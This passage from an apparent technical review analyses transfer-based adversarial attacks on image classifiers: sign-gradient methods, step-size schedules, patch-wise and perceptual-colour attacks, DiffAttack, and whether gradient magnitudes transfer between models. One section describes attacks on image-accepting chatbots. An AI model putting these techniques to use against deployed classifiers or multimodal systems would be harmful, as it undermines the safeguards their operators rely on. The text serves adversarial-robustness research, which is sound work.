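### More iterations, worse transfer

Step length is the other possible cause of poor transfer. Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transfers less well as the number of iterations grows, and later experiments show the same pattern. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built images on ResNet-18. Two steps were enough to fool the surrogate every time, but a single step transferred better than four or more. Tao and colleagues report a steeper fall, with transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 dropping from 37.1% at two iterations to 15.5% at 20.

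Tao and colleagues attribute this to the step size. They rewrite the sign step as the gradient gᵢ multiplied by a step size of α/|gᵢ|. Near a maximum of the loss, where an ordinary gradient method would slow down, a sign attack keeps moving by the same amount. If the loss for one pixel value peaks at a change of 5 levels, an attack with steps of 1.6 reaches 4.8 and then alternates between 6.4 and 4.8.

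Overshooting happens, but it doesn't explain the fall in transfer. The overshoot is never more than one step, and when the step is the budget divided by the number of iterations, more iterations make it smaller. With a budget of 16 levels, the overshoot is at most 8 levels with two iterations and 0.8 with twenty. If overshooting caused the fall, twenty iterations should transfer better than two.

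Part of the explanation may be that I-FGSM adds less noise when it takes more steps, because the steps have more chances to cancel each other. If the signs were random, the mean perturbation would fall from 16 levels with one step to 8 with two and 2.8 with twenty. Momentum largely prevents this and keeps the mean at about 10 levels or more, even on random gradients. That fits what Dong and colleagues found, which is that MI-FGSM holds its success rate over ten iterations.

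It also fits a test in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework and Input Dropout* (2021), which kept the step size fixed while increasing the number of iterations. The test covered attacks with momentum, blurring and random resizing, using steps of 1.6 or 16 levels. On undefended models, fifty iterations beat ten by an average of 6.9%. On defended models, success rose at first and later fell, which looks more like the overfitting that Dong and colleagues had in mind. Tao and colleagues themselves describe the loss curves of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as showing overfitting, which is a different problem from failing to converge.

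### Steps that can only shrink

Their remedy is called MDCS, for monotonically decreasing coordinate-wise step sizes. It starts from MI-FGSM's running total m and gives each pixel value its own multiplier d, which can never rise:

$$d_{t,i}=\min\Big(\frac{1}{|m_{t+1,i}|},\;d_{t-1,i}\Big),\qquad x_{t+1,i}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_{t,i}+\alpha\,d_{t,i}\,m_{t+1,i}\big\}.$$

If d were always 1/|m|, then d times m would be the sign of m and the attack would be MI-FGSM. The minimum stops d from growing again after the running total has shrunk. Since d starts at 1, the distance a value moves works out as

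$$\alpha\,\frac{|m_{t+1,i}|}{\max\big(1,\;\max_{s\le t}|m_{s+1,i}|\big)}.$$

MDCS changes a pixel value by a full sign step whenever the value's running gradient total sets a new record above 1, and by a proportionally shorter step otherwise. Suppose the gradient at a pixel value is +1 five times and then −1 five times, so the running total climbs to 5 and falls back to 0. MI-FGSM keeps taking full upward steps while the total falls and ends at 14.4 levels. With the same α, MDCS takes steps of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of the full length during the fall and ends at 11.2. MDCS therefore restores some of the magnitude information that the sign removes, mainly how large a value's total is compared with its own earlier totals.

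How far the attack also restores differences between pixels depends on the scale of the gradient, because of the 1 in the denominator. The published algorithm uses MI-FGSM's normalisation, which causes the same problem here as it did for tanh without Adam. The entries are so small that d stays at 1 throughout and the image hardly moves. The experiments must have used some other scaling or a different starting value for d. If the gradient were divided by its average absolute entry, which is a natural choice, entries above the average would take a full first step and smaller ones would move in proportion to their size. That is a straight-line version of the tanh curve in AI-FGTM, so an attack meant to repair the step rule would end up close to one that replaces the sign. If d instead started without a cap, the first step would be an ordinary sign step.

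### Results for MDCS

Tao and colleagues added the rule to MI-FGSM and to two stronger attacks, MEF and OPS. MEF samples points near the image to look for flat regions of high loss. OPS averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations. The table gives the percentage-point change in average success on six unseen models for each surrogate.

| Base attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
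|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | +4.2 | +1.6 | +4.6 |
| MEF | −0.2 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| OPS | +0.9 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 36.3% to 41.3% when attacks built on ResNet-50 were transferred to Inception v3. MEF's success rate on the vision transformer ViT-B fell from 65.3% to 58.7%, a large loss that is not visible in its average. MI-FGSM gained a little over one point on average across eight defended models. OPS had little room to improve with ResNet-50 because its success rate was already above 88% on every unseen model.

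The comparison doesn't control for step length. The baselines used their standard settings, which for MI-FGSM means steps of 1.6 levels. MDCS multiplies that by a factor γ, which Tao and colleagues tuned between 2 and 4, so its full step is 3.2 to 6.4 levels. With γ = 2, the pixel value in the example above reaches the 16-level edge at the fifth step and stays there, which is further than it moves under MI-FGSM. An MI-FGSM baseline with the same longer steps would show how much the shrinking multiplier contributes, but the published comparisons don't include one. Step length does affect how well sign attacks transfer. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) varied it by up to 20% either way and found that several momentum attacks transferred better with longer steps, though too long a step could reduce transfer.

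Tao and colleagues' own test of γ suggests the same. From ResNet-50 to Inception v3, success rose with γ and levelled off at around 47% once γ passed 2. This doesn't match the 41.3% in their main results for the same pair of models. They write that γ trades off transfer against imperceptibility, but also that raising it improved five of seven measures of imperceptibility. These claims contradict each other, and the second would be surprising because γ lengthens every step.

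Attacks on models that match images with text offer better evidence for the rule. In these tests, the PGD baseline took ten steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, so its steps were long enough to reach the edge in four. Adding MDCS to SA-AET, one of the strongest attacks of this kind, raised its success rate from 25.2% to 33.4% when transferring from one version of CLIP to another model, TCL. MDCS also helped on nearly all the other unseen pairs.

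### The convergence theorem

Tao and colleagues also prove that MDCS with momentum approaches the maximum of the loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. The proof makes assumptions that the experiments do not meet:

- The theorem has α shrink as γ/√t, whereas the experiments hold it constant at εγ/T.
- The result is about the average of all the images along the way, but an attacker uses the last one.
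- The loss must be concave over the box, like a hill with a single top.

They defend the assumption that the loss is concave by noting that a successful attack ends at a higher loss than it began with. But a linear or convex loss can also increase, so this doesn't show that the loss is concave. For a ReLU network with cross-entropy, the loss is convex inside each linear region, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

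Even granting all three, the guarantee would mean little after ten iterations, because the bound includes a constant that multiplies the number of pixel values in the image and is about 1,000 with the momentum settings Tao and colleagues used. The maximum is also the surrogate's, so an attack that reached it exactly could still be overfitted to that model.

### Should the steps rise or fall?

MDCS and AI-FGTM conflict less than their wording suggests, because they adjust different quantities. AI-FGTM increases the distance that every pixel value can move in one step, by a factor of about 2.1 over ten iterations. MDCS reduces the multiplier d. If a value's gradient is steady, its running total grows as fast as d shrinks, so once the total has passed 1, the value moves the same distance at each iteration.

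The main dispute is over step-size schedules for the whole image, which researchers have tested while keeping the sign. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argued that the gradient's direction is most transferable near the original image, since a single step transfers so well, and that larger early steps should therefore help. They tried four decreasing schedules with I-FGSM and gained 2.7 to 3.0 points on average, but the attack still transferred less well than FGSM. They concluded that the last steps were too short to matter and switched to increasing steps. They kept the same premise, reasoning that an image that moves slowly at first spends more iterations near the original, where its gradients transfer best.

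Zhang, Yao and Wang ran a larger comparison, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. They describe the step sizes as increasing, but all their formulas produce decreasing ones. The figures are average success rates at ten iterations, in per cent. The PI-FGSM attack passes the clipped part of a large step on to neighbouring pixels.

| Schedule | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 36.1 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 69.5 |
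| Logarithmic | 35.9 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 73.9 |
| Linear | 35.7 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| Exponential | 37.8 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| Inverse power | 38.4 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 69.7 |

The paper says that scheduling consistently improves all seven attacks tested. This is true if the best schedule for each attack is picked after seeing the results, but seven of the 28 combinations of attack and schedule did worse than constant steps. The best schedule for MI-FGSM improved its success rate by 4.3 points, about as much as adding MDCS did with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, though the two experiments used different surrogates and victims. For I-FGSM, the number of iterations matters far more than the schedule, and the best number gives a success rate of 51.6%.

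The exponential schedule's result also limits how much of the earlier decline shrinking noise can explain. The schedule's first step uses 63% of the budget, and the later steps can't undo it. With random signs, the mean perturbation would be 10.1 levels, compared with 3.9 for constant steps. If I-FGSM needed only extra noise, this schedule should have helped it a great deal, but it added only 1.7 points.

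The dual example helps much more than the rising steps that Zhang, Liu and colleagues paired it with. It uses two images. The first takes ordinary sign steps and is used only to collect gradients. The second, which becomes the adversarial image, moves by the sign of the average of all gradients collected so far. In tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, this raised I-FGSM from 36.1% to 48.9% with constant steps. Their logarithmic schedule then added 1.7 points, while the linear and exponential schedules lowered the result by 8.0 and 9.6 points.

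## Third view: visibility depends on where the noise falls

Sign steps, their replacements and step schedules all use the gradient to set how far each pixel value moves. The gradient measures how that value affects the classifier, which has little to do with whether a viewer would notice the change. Some researchers think this is the main fault. They argue that a cap on the change to each pixel value is a poor measure of visibility, so changing the sign function doesn't fix the underlying problem.

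Zhao, Liu and Larson write in *Adversarial Color Enhancement* that such caps are well known to be a weak measure of perceived similarity. Their proposals, and others like them, either rearrange the noise within the cap or drop the cap.

### Texture, colour and scale

Suppose the pixel values in a patch of clear sky have a standard deviation of 1 level. Random changes of 8 levels up or down raise it to about 8.1, so nearly all the variation a viewer sees there is noise. In grass with a standard deviation of 40, the same noise raises it to 40.8, a 2% increase.

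The visibility of noise also depends on its colour. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added random noise of up to 15 levels to one channel of a plain green patch with red, green and blue values of 15, 240 and 15. The noise was visible in the green channel, but identical noise in the blue channel was not. Blue contributes only about 7% of a white screen's brightness, compared with 72% for green, and this patch contains very little blue light. A sign step moves all three channels by the same amount, regardless of how visible the change is in each.

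The visibility of noise also depends on its spatial frequency, or how often its pattern repeats across the visual field. The eye is most sensitive to roughly three to five repetitions per degree. On a desktop monitor at arm's length, one degree covers about 40 pixels, so noise that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats 20 times per degree, while alternating patches five pixels wide repeat four times. Smoothing the noise can therefore make it easier to see, even if no pixel changes by more than before.

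### Noise in patches

The patch-wise attack, PI-FGSM, keeps the 16-level budget and arranges the noise in clusters. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (*Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, 2020) designed it for transfer. They observed that different networks rely on different regions of an image, but that these regions are usually clusters of pixels, so clustered noise should disturb more of them than scattered noise.

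The attack multiplies the usual step by a factor β and keeps a running total, a, of the changes it has tried to make. Whatever exceeds the budget becomes the overflow, C, which the attack passes to neighbouring pixels:

$$C=\max(|a|-\epsilon,\,0)\,\mathrm{sign}(a),$$

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x_t+\beta\,\frac{\epsilon}{T}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)+\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(W*C)\Big\}.$$

Here T is the number of iterations, γ sets the size of the second step, and W averages the overflow of the surrounding pixels, leaving out the pixel itself. If most of a pixel's neighbours overflow upwards, the second step pushes that pixel up too.

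The attack uses the sign twice. With the settings for ordinary victim models (ten iterations, β = 10 and γ = 16), each of the two steps changes a value by 16 levels or not at all. After clipping, each value ends up 16 levels lower, unchanged or 16 levels higher, unless it hits 0 or 255. Nearly every value reaches the 16-level limit at the first iteration, and its change can return to zero only if the overflow from its neighbours cancels exactly. The mean size of the perturbation should therefore be close to 16 levels, and the PSNR close to the lowest the budget permits.

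The transfer results are good, especially on defended models. The first column below averages the results for four surrogates, each tested against four ordinary victim models, and the second averages the results for the same surrogates against three adversarially trained victims.

| Attack | Ordinary victims (%) | Adversarially trained victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 39.3 | 15.3 |
| FGSM with a blurred gradient | – | 31.1 |
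| MI-FGSM | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| PI-FGSM | 60.5 | 40.1 |

The two FGSM rows isolate the effect of how the noise is arranged. Both attacks take a single step of 16 levels, so they add almost the same amount of noise. Blurring the gradient only makes neighbouring pixels change together, and this doubles the success rate on adversarially trained victim models.

Most of PI-FGSM's lead over MI-FGSM on ordinary victims comes from DenseNet-161, where the lead averages 15 points. On the others it is about 1 point. DenseNet takes smaller images, so the adversarial image has to be shrunk first, and Gao and colleagues suggest that patches survive shrinking better than fine noise does. They also found that the best patch size depends on the victim. It was 3 by 3 pixels for ordinary networks, 7 by 7 for adversarially trained ones, and 21 by 21 for a set of stronger defences.

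Attackers can also encourage smooth noise through the loss. The Transferable Adversarial Perturbations attack, which Wang and colleagues describe in their review, rewards perturbations that remain large after averaging over neighbouring pixels. This favours smooth noise because fine noise mostly cancels out in the average.

None of this makes the noise harder to see. In their follow-up on targeted attacks, *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues even criticize the usual step size for leaving most pixels with noise far below the budget, whereas Zou and colleagues had criticized sign attacks for adding too much.

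### Measuring colour difference instead

Zhao, Liu and Larson replaced the pixel budget with CIEDE2000, an industry formula for how different two colours look. For each pixel, it combines the differences in lightness (L), colour strength or chroma (C) and hue (H):

$$\Delta E=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\Big)^2+\Delta R}.$$

The weights S come from large studies of human viewers, and ΔR corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue. According to a rough guide in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance.

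The faster attack, PerC-AL, alternates between two goals. While the surrogate still labels the image correctly, the attack takes a step along the raw gradient, scaled to a set Euclidean length. Once the surrogate misclassifies the image, the attack steps in the direction that most reduces the total colour difference. It crosses back and forth over the decision boundary up to 1,000 times and keeps the successful image with the smallest colour difference. It uses no sign step and no cap on individual pixel values.

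The table compares it with two attacks that also search for a small change that succeeds. I-FGSM searches for the smallest maximum change, while DDN, a raw-gradient attack, searches for the shortest perturbation. All three were targeted attacks on Inception v3 and succeeded on every image. The last column gives the root-mean-square colour difference per pixel, which is the reported colour distance divided by 299, the square root of the number of pixels.

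| Attack | Largest change (levels) | Euclidean length (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Colour difference per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1.59 | 2.51 | 1.06 |
| DDN | 7.62 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| PerC-AL | 17.04 | 1.13 | 0.19 |

I-FGSM makes the smallest change and PerC-AL the largest when measured by L∞, but the order reverses when measured by colour difference. This is strong evidence that the L∞ bound is a poor guide to perceived colour change. PerC-AL also halves DDN's colour difference even though its perturbation is 38% longer, so it must be placing the change where the colour-difference formula gives it less weight. The comparison favours PerC-AL because PerC-AL minimises colour difference, and an average can hide a few conspicuous pixels.

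When Zhao and colleagues required the surrogate to be wrong by a wide margin, the average success rate on three unseen models was 7.0% for I-FGSM, 4.6% for PerC-AL and 3.7% for DDN. PerC-AL improves stealth a great deal, but it transfers only slightly better than DDN, fooling each unseen model on about seven more images out of 767 on average.

It also works mainly in strongly coloured areas. Zhao and colleagues concede that noise still shows in smooth areas of weak colour, such as a grey wall. They therefore tried accounting for texture by measuring the variation in each 3-by-3-pixel square and giving colour changes less weight where the variation was high. This moved noise out of the smooth areas in their example. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) similarly combines a perceptual colour space with a rule that protects smooth regions. Texture rules are limited,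 however, when a picture is mostly sky and has few places to hide noise.

### Changing a latent code

A more radical approach is to stop editing pixels. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion removes noise in steps from a latent code, a compressed array of numbers, and then turns the code into a picture.

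DiffAttack first runs the process backwards on the original image for 5 of 20 steps, which gives a partly noisy code. It then adjusts that code over 30 iterations, regenerating the picture each time, to minimise

$$10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+10{,}000\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transfer}}+100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}}.$$

The attack term falls as the surrogate's loss rises. The transfer term uses the generator's attention maps, which link the object's name to positions in the picture. It pushes that attention to spread evenly, on the theory that changes which confuse the generator will also confuse other models. The structure term keeps a second set of attention maps, which reflect the picture's layout, close to those of the original.

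The attack takes no sign step on the pixels and has no pixel budget. Its optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam, so the first update still moves every entry of the latent code by nearly the same amount, but the generator turns that update into uneven changes across the picture.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack against several others on the standard 1,000 images, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The table shows success rates, converted from their accuracy figures and averaged over ten unseen models. The sign attacks all had a budget of 16.

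| Attack | Sign step? | Success from ResNet-50 (%) | FID | Success from Inception v3 (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Yes | 50.2 | 81.2 | 39.4 | 80.5 |
| TI-FGSM (blurred gradient) | Yes | 33.4 | 66.0 | 19.5 | 62.8 |
| PI-FGSM | Yes | 49.5 | 97.9 | 41.6 | 92.5 |
| PerC-AL | No | 13.2 | 58.2 | 10.6 | 58.4 |
| DiffAttack | No | 60.8 | 62.6 | 34.6 | 62.3 |

Unaltered images have an FID of 57.8, and the ten models other than ResNet-50 mislabel 11.0% of them, so PerC-AL barely transfers. PI-FGSM has the worst FID, as its near-maximal noise would suggest. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack has a better FID than MI-FGSM and transfers better. In the main comparison, it transferred better than MI-FGSM from five of the six surrogates, all except Inception v3.

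FID is a weak measure of stealth in this experiment, though. Chen and colleagues calculated it against the ImageNet validation set, so it measures whether the images as a group look like ordinary photographs. That favors a generator trained to make natural-looking pictures, even if it visibly changes an object. In further experiments, they also used LPIPS, which compares each image with its own original.

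In the ablations, which all use Inception v3 as the surrogate, inverting five steps instead of ten accounts for most of the improvement in naturalness, cutting the FID from 97.9 to 66.7. Structure control and a better initial reconstruction lower it further to 62.3. Spreading the generator's attention, the more original idea, adds only 1.1 points to the success rate. Restricting the changes to the main object lowers the FID to about 59 but also lowers the success rate by 8 to 11 points, perhaps because classifiers also use the background.

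Chen and colleagues say that DiffAttack resists defences that clean their input, such as DiffPure. Cleaning with DiffPure raised Inception v3's accuracy from 13.9% to 27.8% under DiffAttack, and from 0% to 21.5% under PI-FGSM, a patch-wise attack. Accuracy rose less under DiffAttack, but PI-FGSM was still the stronger attack after cleaning.

Guo and colleagues say in their survey that changing a model's internal representations often gives better transfer than changing pixels. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues supports this mainly for vision transformers. These are average success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

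| Attack | Three convolutional networks (%) | Four vision transformers (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| PI-FGSM | 64.0 | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| DiffAttack | 49.9 | 41.7 | 43.6 |

Of the three attacks, the patch-wise attack does best on convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet and Inception, and worst on transformers. DiffAttack does almost twice as well as MI-FGSM on transformers but no better on convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower success there to its emphasis on imperceptibility. It also takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues found that it transferred poorly in targeted attacks.

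### The case for keeping the pixel budget

Critics of the sign can reply that restricting noise to textured areas doesn't determine how to distribute it within them. In the earlier sky-and-grass example, a sign step of 8 levels confined to the grass raised the loss by 32. A raw-gradient step in the grass with the same maximum would change the two values by 8 and 2.7 and raise the loss by 26.7, with a third less noise. The attacker still has to choose between a larger increase in loss and less noise, just as without the texture rule.

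The colour experiment supports this reply. DDN doesn't use the sign, but like I-FGSM it measures changes in red, green and blue values. Switching from I-FGSM to DDN achieves 79% of the reduction in colour difference gained by switching from I-FGSM to PerC-AL, and the perceptual measure achieves the rest. The split is approximate because DDN also limits the perturbation's length instead of its largest entry, but most of the improvement didn't need a model of human colour vision.

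A pixel budget is an imperfect measure of visibility, but it gives every attack the same limit. Without one, the results depend on how tightly each attack's design limits changes to the image. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack had a success rate of 61.8% and an FID of 63.9. When Chen and colleagues removed its structure controls, success rose to 74.5% and the FID to 96.2. A sign attack combining momentum, random resizing and random changes to the image's frequencies reached 73.8%, with an FID of 104.5. By these measures, most of DiffAttack's advantage in naturalness over the sign attack came from controls that also reduced its transfer.

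## Does the size of a gradient carry over from one model to another?

Attacks that restore the gradient's relative sizes rely on those sizes being similar in the victim model. If a pixel value that strongly affects the surrogate's loss usually has a strong effect on other models' losses too, taking the sign discards information that an attacker could use, but if the sizes are peculiar to the surrogate, taking the sign removes noise. In one case, however, the sizes can't improve transfer even if every model shares them.

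### A case in which size can't help

The argument extends Goodfellow and colleagues' derivation of the sign step to an unknown victim. They don't make it themselves, so its assumptions need stating. An attacker doesn't know the victim's gradient, g_v, but can estimate it from the surrogate's gradient, g_s. Let ĝ be the best estimate, meaning the average of g_v over all the victims that the attacker considers plausible given g_s. Assume that:

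- The victim's loss is linear across the whole box that the budget allows.
- The pixel budget ε is the only limit, so visible noise costs nothing extra.
- The attacker wants the largest rise in the victim's loss on average.

The average rise from a perturbation δ is then ĝ·δ, and the best perturbation follows as before:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[g_v\cdot\delta\mid g_s\big]=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\hat g\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|\hat g_i|,\qquad \text{reached at }\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g).$$

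Only the signs of ĝ matter, however well the sizes carry over. A full sign step is the best possible attack if the victim's gradient is an exact copy of the surrogate's, and also if the sizes are unrelated but the signs agree more often than not. Moving pixel values in proportion to their gradients can't beat it in either case.

Shared gradient sizes would still help an attacker who wants less noise. The attacker could leave unchanged the half of the input entries where the surrogate's gradient is smallest. If the gradient entries are Gaussian, this reduces the rise in the surrogate's loss by 20%, and the rise in the loss of a victim that shares those sizes falls by the same percentage. If the victim's sizes are unrelated to the surrogate's and the signs agree equally often for large and small entries, the reduction on the victim is 50%.

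Using the average loss is a simplification, because an image either fools the victim or doesn't. If the errors in ĝ are Gaussian and independent between pixel values, ε sign(ĝ) remains the best perturbation while the chance of success is below one half. It maximises both the expected rise in loss and the spread around it, and a wide spread helps an attack that would fall short on average. Above one half, it can help to make smaller changes to the pixel values where ĝ is smallest in magnitude, because changing them adds uncertainty and raises the loss very little.

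### Where size can still help

Under these assumptions, gradient size can improve transfer only through curvature in the victim's loss, the path an attack takes over many steps, or corrections to the estimated signs.

Curvature can make a clipped raw gradient better than the sign step. If moving value i by δᵢ raises the victim's loss by ĝᵢδᵢ − ½hδᵢ², with the same positive h for every value, the best change is ĝᵢ/h, clipped to the budget. With ĝ = (8, 1), h = 0.5 and a budget of 16, this gives (16, 2) and raises the loss by 65. The sign step, (16, 16), raises it by only 16 because the second value overshoots. If the loss curves upwards instead, its maximum is again at a corner of the box.

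*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020), which studies curvature in optimisation generally, finds sign steps preferable to raw-gradient steps when most of the curvature comes from individual coordinates rather than interactions between them, and the strongest curvature is much greater than the average. The paper reports that both properties are common in deep networks, but the curvature of a loss over an image's pixels may differ.

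The path matters because an iterative sign attack doesn't usually end at ε sign(ĝ). I-FGSM can leave a value short of the edge when its gradient changes sign along the way, and it gives every iteration equal weight. Suppose the gradients at one pixel value over three iterations are +5, −1 and −2. The three sign steps add up to one step down, although the gradients sum to +2. Momentum with μ = 1 sums the gradients before taking the sign, so their size has some effect. That may be why Cheng and colleagues' fixed-length step beat I-FGSM on ordinary victims but didn't beat MI-FGSM.

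Blurring adds up gradients across neighbouring pixels, sampling does so across nearby images, and attacks on several models do so across surrogates. All three take the sign after adding, so one large gradient can outweigh several small ones of the opposite sign. This improves the estimate of the victim's sign if a large surrogate gradient is better evidence of that sign than a small one.

### When a better gradient survives the sign

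Changing the surrogate's gradient changes a sign step only where an entry's sign flips. Suppose the victim's gradient is (1, 3), and an attacker improves the raw step from (3, 1) to (2, 2). The raw step now raises the victim's loss by 8 instead of 6, but both steps have the sign (1, 1), so a sign attack gains nothing.

Two papers from 2026 analyse this problem for attacks on models that combine images and text. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attack chatbots that accept images. Their attack matches parts of the adversarial image to parts of a target image. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a better matching rule brings the victim closer to the target than a cruder rule does, after one ordinary gradient step. Since the attack itself takes sign steps, they derive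 a further condition under which the advantage survives:

$$\lVert g_v\rVert_2\,\lVert b_1-b_0\rVert_2+\frac{L}{2}\big(\lVert s_1\rVert_2^2+\lVert s_0\rVert_2^2\big)<\alpha\nu .$$

Here s₁ and s₀ are the steps that the two rules produce after signing and clipping, and b₁ and b₀ are how much signing and clipping change each step. L limits how sharply the victim's objective can curve, and αν is the guaranteed advantage of the better raw step, to first order. This advantage is sure to survive only if signing and clipping change both steps in nearly the same way and the victim's objective doesn't curve much. Shorter steps reduce the curvature term faster than the advantage, but Jia and colleagues point out that the effect of signing may shrink no faster than the advantage, so small steps don't guarantee that the advantage survives.

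This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very strict. The raw advantage is at most the length of the victim's gradient, times the length of the difference between the two raw steps, times the cosine of the angle between that gradient and that difference. If the cosine is 0.01, the condition allows signing and clipping to change the difference by at most 1% of its length, even without curvature. An advantage can survive when the condition isn't met, and does if the better gradient corrects enough signs. Jia and colleagues show that improvement is possible with a one-variable example in which the cruder rule's gradient has the wrong sign and the better rule's has the right one.

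Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, try to remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate. They optimise a second perturbation on a nearly blank image, which is the dataset average plus a little noise. They then add that perturbation to the original image and use the gradient there as an estimate of the surrogate's bias. The attack subtracts from its main gradient some of the component that points in the same direction as this estimate.

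They prove that the sign step can't reverse this correction: after signing and clipping, the overlap with the bias is never greater than it would have been without the correction. The correction pushes each entry away from the sign of its bias, so any sign it reverses ends up opposed to the bias. (The proof leaves aside entries that are exactly zero or already stuck at the edge of the budget.)

Reducing overlap with the surrogate's bias doesn't necessarily increase the effect on the victim. Yu and colleagues derive a gain on the victim only for the unsigned step, to first order, and only if the victim's gradient points against the bias. Their theorem gives no gain if the bias is merely irrelevant to the victim. For a signed step without clipping, the condition is that the victim's gradient opposes the bias, on balance, at the entries whose signs the correction reverses.

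Their experiments suggest that the full attack helps on unseen models. Its final perturbation beat the uncorrected one 99.1% of the time on TCL and 76% to 79% of the time on two versions of CLIP. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the final perturbation also follows an additional gradient. The cosine between the change in the perturbation and the victim model's gradient was only 0.0082 on TCL and about 0.001 on CLIP. In so many dimensions, even a cosine this small can accompany a consistent difference in loss.

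### Measurements on real models

Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient on the Performance*, compared a sign step, ε sign(g), with what they call a gradient magnitude step, εg. The name is misleading because εg keeps the signs as well as the sizes. A step using only the sizes would be of little use, because moving every value up by |gᵢ| changes a linear loss by the sum of gᵢ|gᵢ|, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel.

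At ε = 0.1, the sign step cut the accuracy of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 63.5% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the raw gradient step cut it to 36.2%. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 2.4% with the sign step and to 2.7% with the raw gradient step. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the raw gradient can fool a network with imperceptible noise.

The two attacks add different amounts of noise at the same ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the sign step moves every value by about 25 levels out of 255, while the raw step moves each value by 0.1 times its gradient. A difference in gradient scale could explain why the raw step did so much better on ResNet-18. The tests also used the same network to build and classify the images, so they don't directly measure transfer.

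They also observe that the outline of a handwritten digit is recognisable in pictures of the gradient but not in pictures of its sign. Because the outline comes from the image rather than the network, there is some reason to expect different models' gradients to have large entries in similar places.

Zhang and colleagues compared a surrogate's steps with a victim's raw gradient, using the four networks from their main transfer tests. The staircase weights raised the cosine similarity between the two by an average of 37.8% over plain sign steps.

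If the victim's gradient sizes were unrelated to the surrogate's, and the signs agreed equally often at every size, the weights would lengthen the step by 15% without aligning it any better, so the victim's cosine would fall by 13%. If ĝ were a scaled-down copy of the surrogate's gradient, the victim's cosine would rise by 31%, the same proportion as the surrogate's (from 0.64 to 0.84). The measured rise slightly exceeds 31%, so the surrogate's sizes seem to carry information about the victim.

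This could happen even if the victim's large entries are in different places, because the surrogate's large entries may predict the victim's signs more reliably than its small ones do. For example, suppose the two gradients are jointly Gaussian with a cosine of 0.1, so the absolute sizes of their entries are almost unrelated. Their signs then agree for 53% of entries overall, but for 62% of those where the surrogate's entry is three times its root-mean-square size.

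Zhang and colleagues' measurement also has two limits. First, the two attacks produce different images after the first step, so their gradients are no longer taken at the same points. Second, the cosine shows how well a step of fixed Euclidean length would work, but the attack instead limits how much each pixel can change. An attack can therefore have a better cosine without working better under that limit.

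### Noise in the surrogate's gradient

If a gradient's size changes when the image barely changes, that size is unlikely to carry over to another model. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured this stability by adding random noise of about one level to ImageNet images and recomputing the gradient. The table gives the cosine between the original and recomputed gradients, and the share of the gradient's squared length that is noise, calculated from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

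| Surrogate | Training | Cosine with the nearby gradient | Share that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0.36 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0.64 | 50% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 0.81 | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 0.90 | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | On adversarial images | 0.98 | 3% |

On an ordinary ResNet-50, then, about half of a raw-gradient step is noise. This partly supports discarding sizes, but noise can also reverse signs, most easily those of small entries, and a sign step moves those entries as far as the rest. Averaging the gradient over nearby points reduces the noise and should make the gradient's sizes more useful. The results for the sigmoid attack without momentum fit this explanation, since rescaling helped that attack about twice as much with sampling as without.

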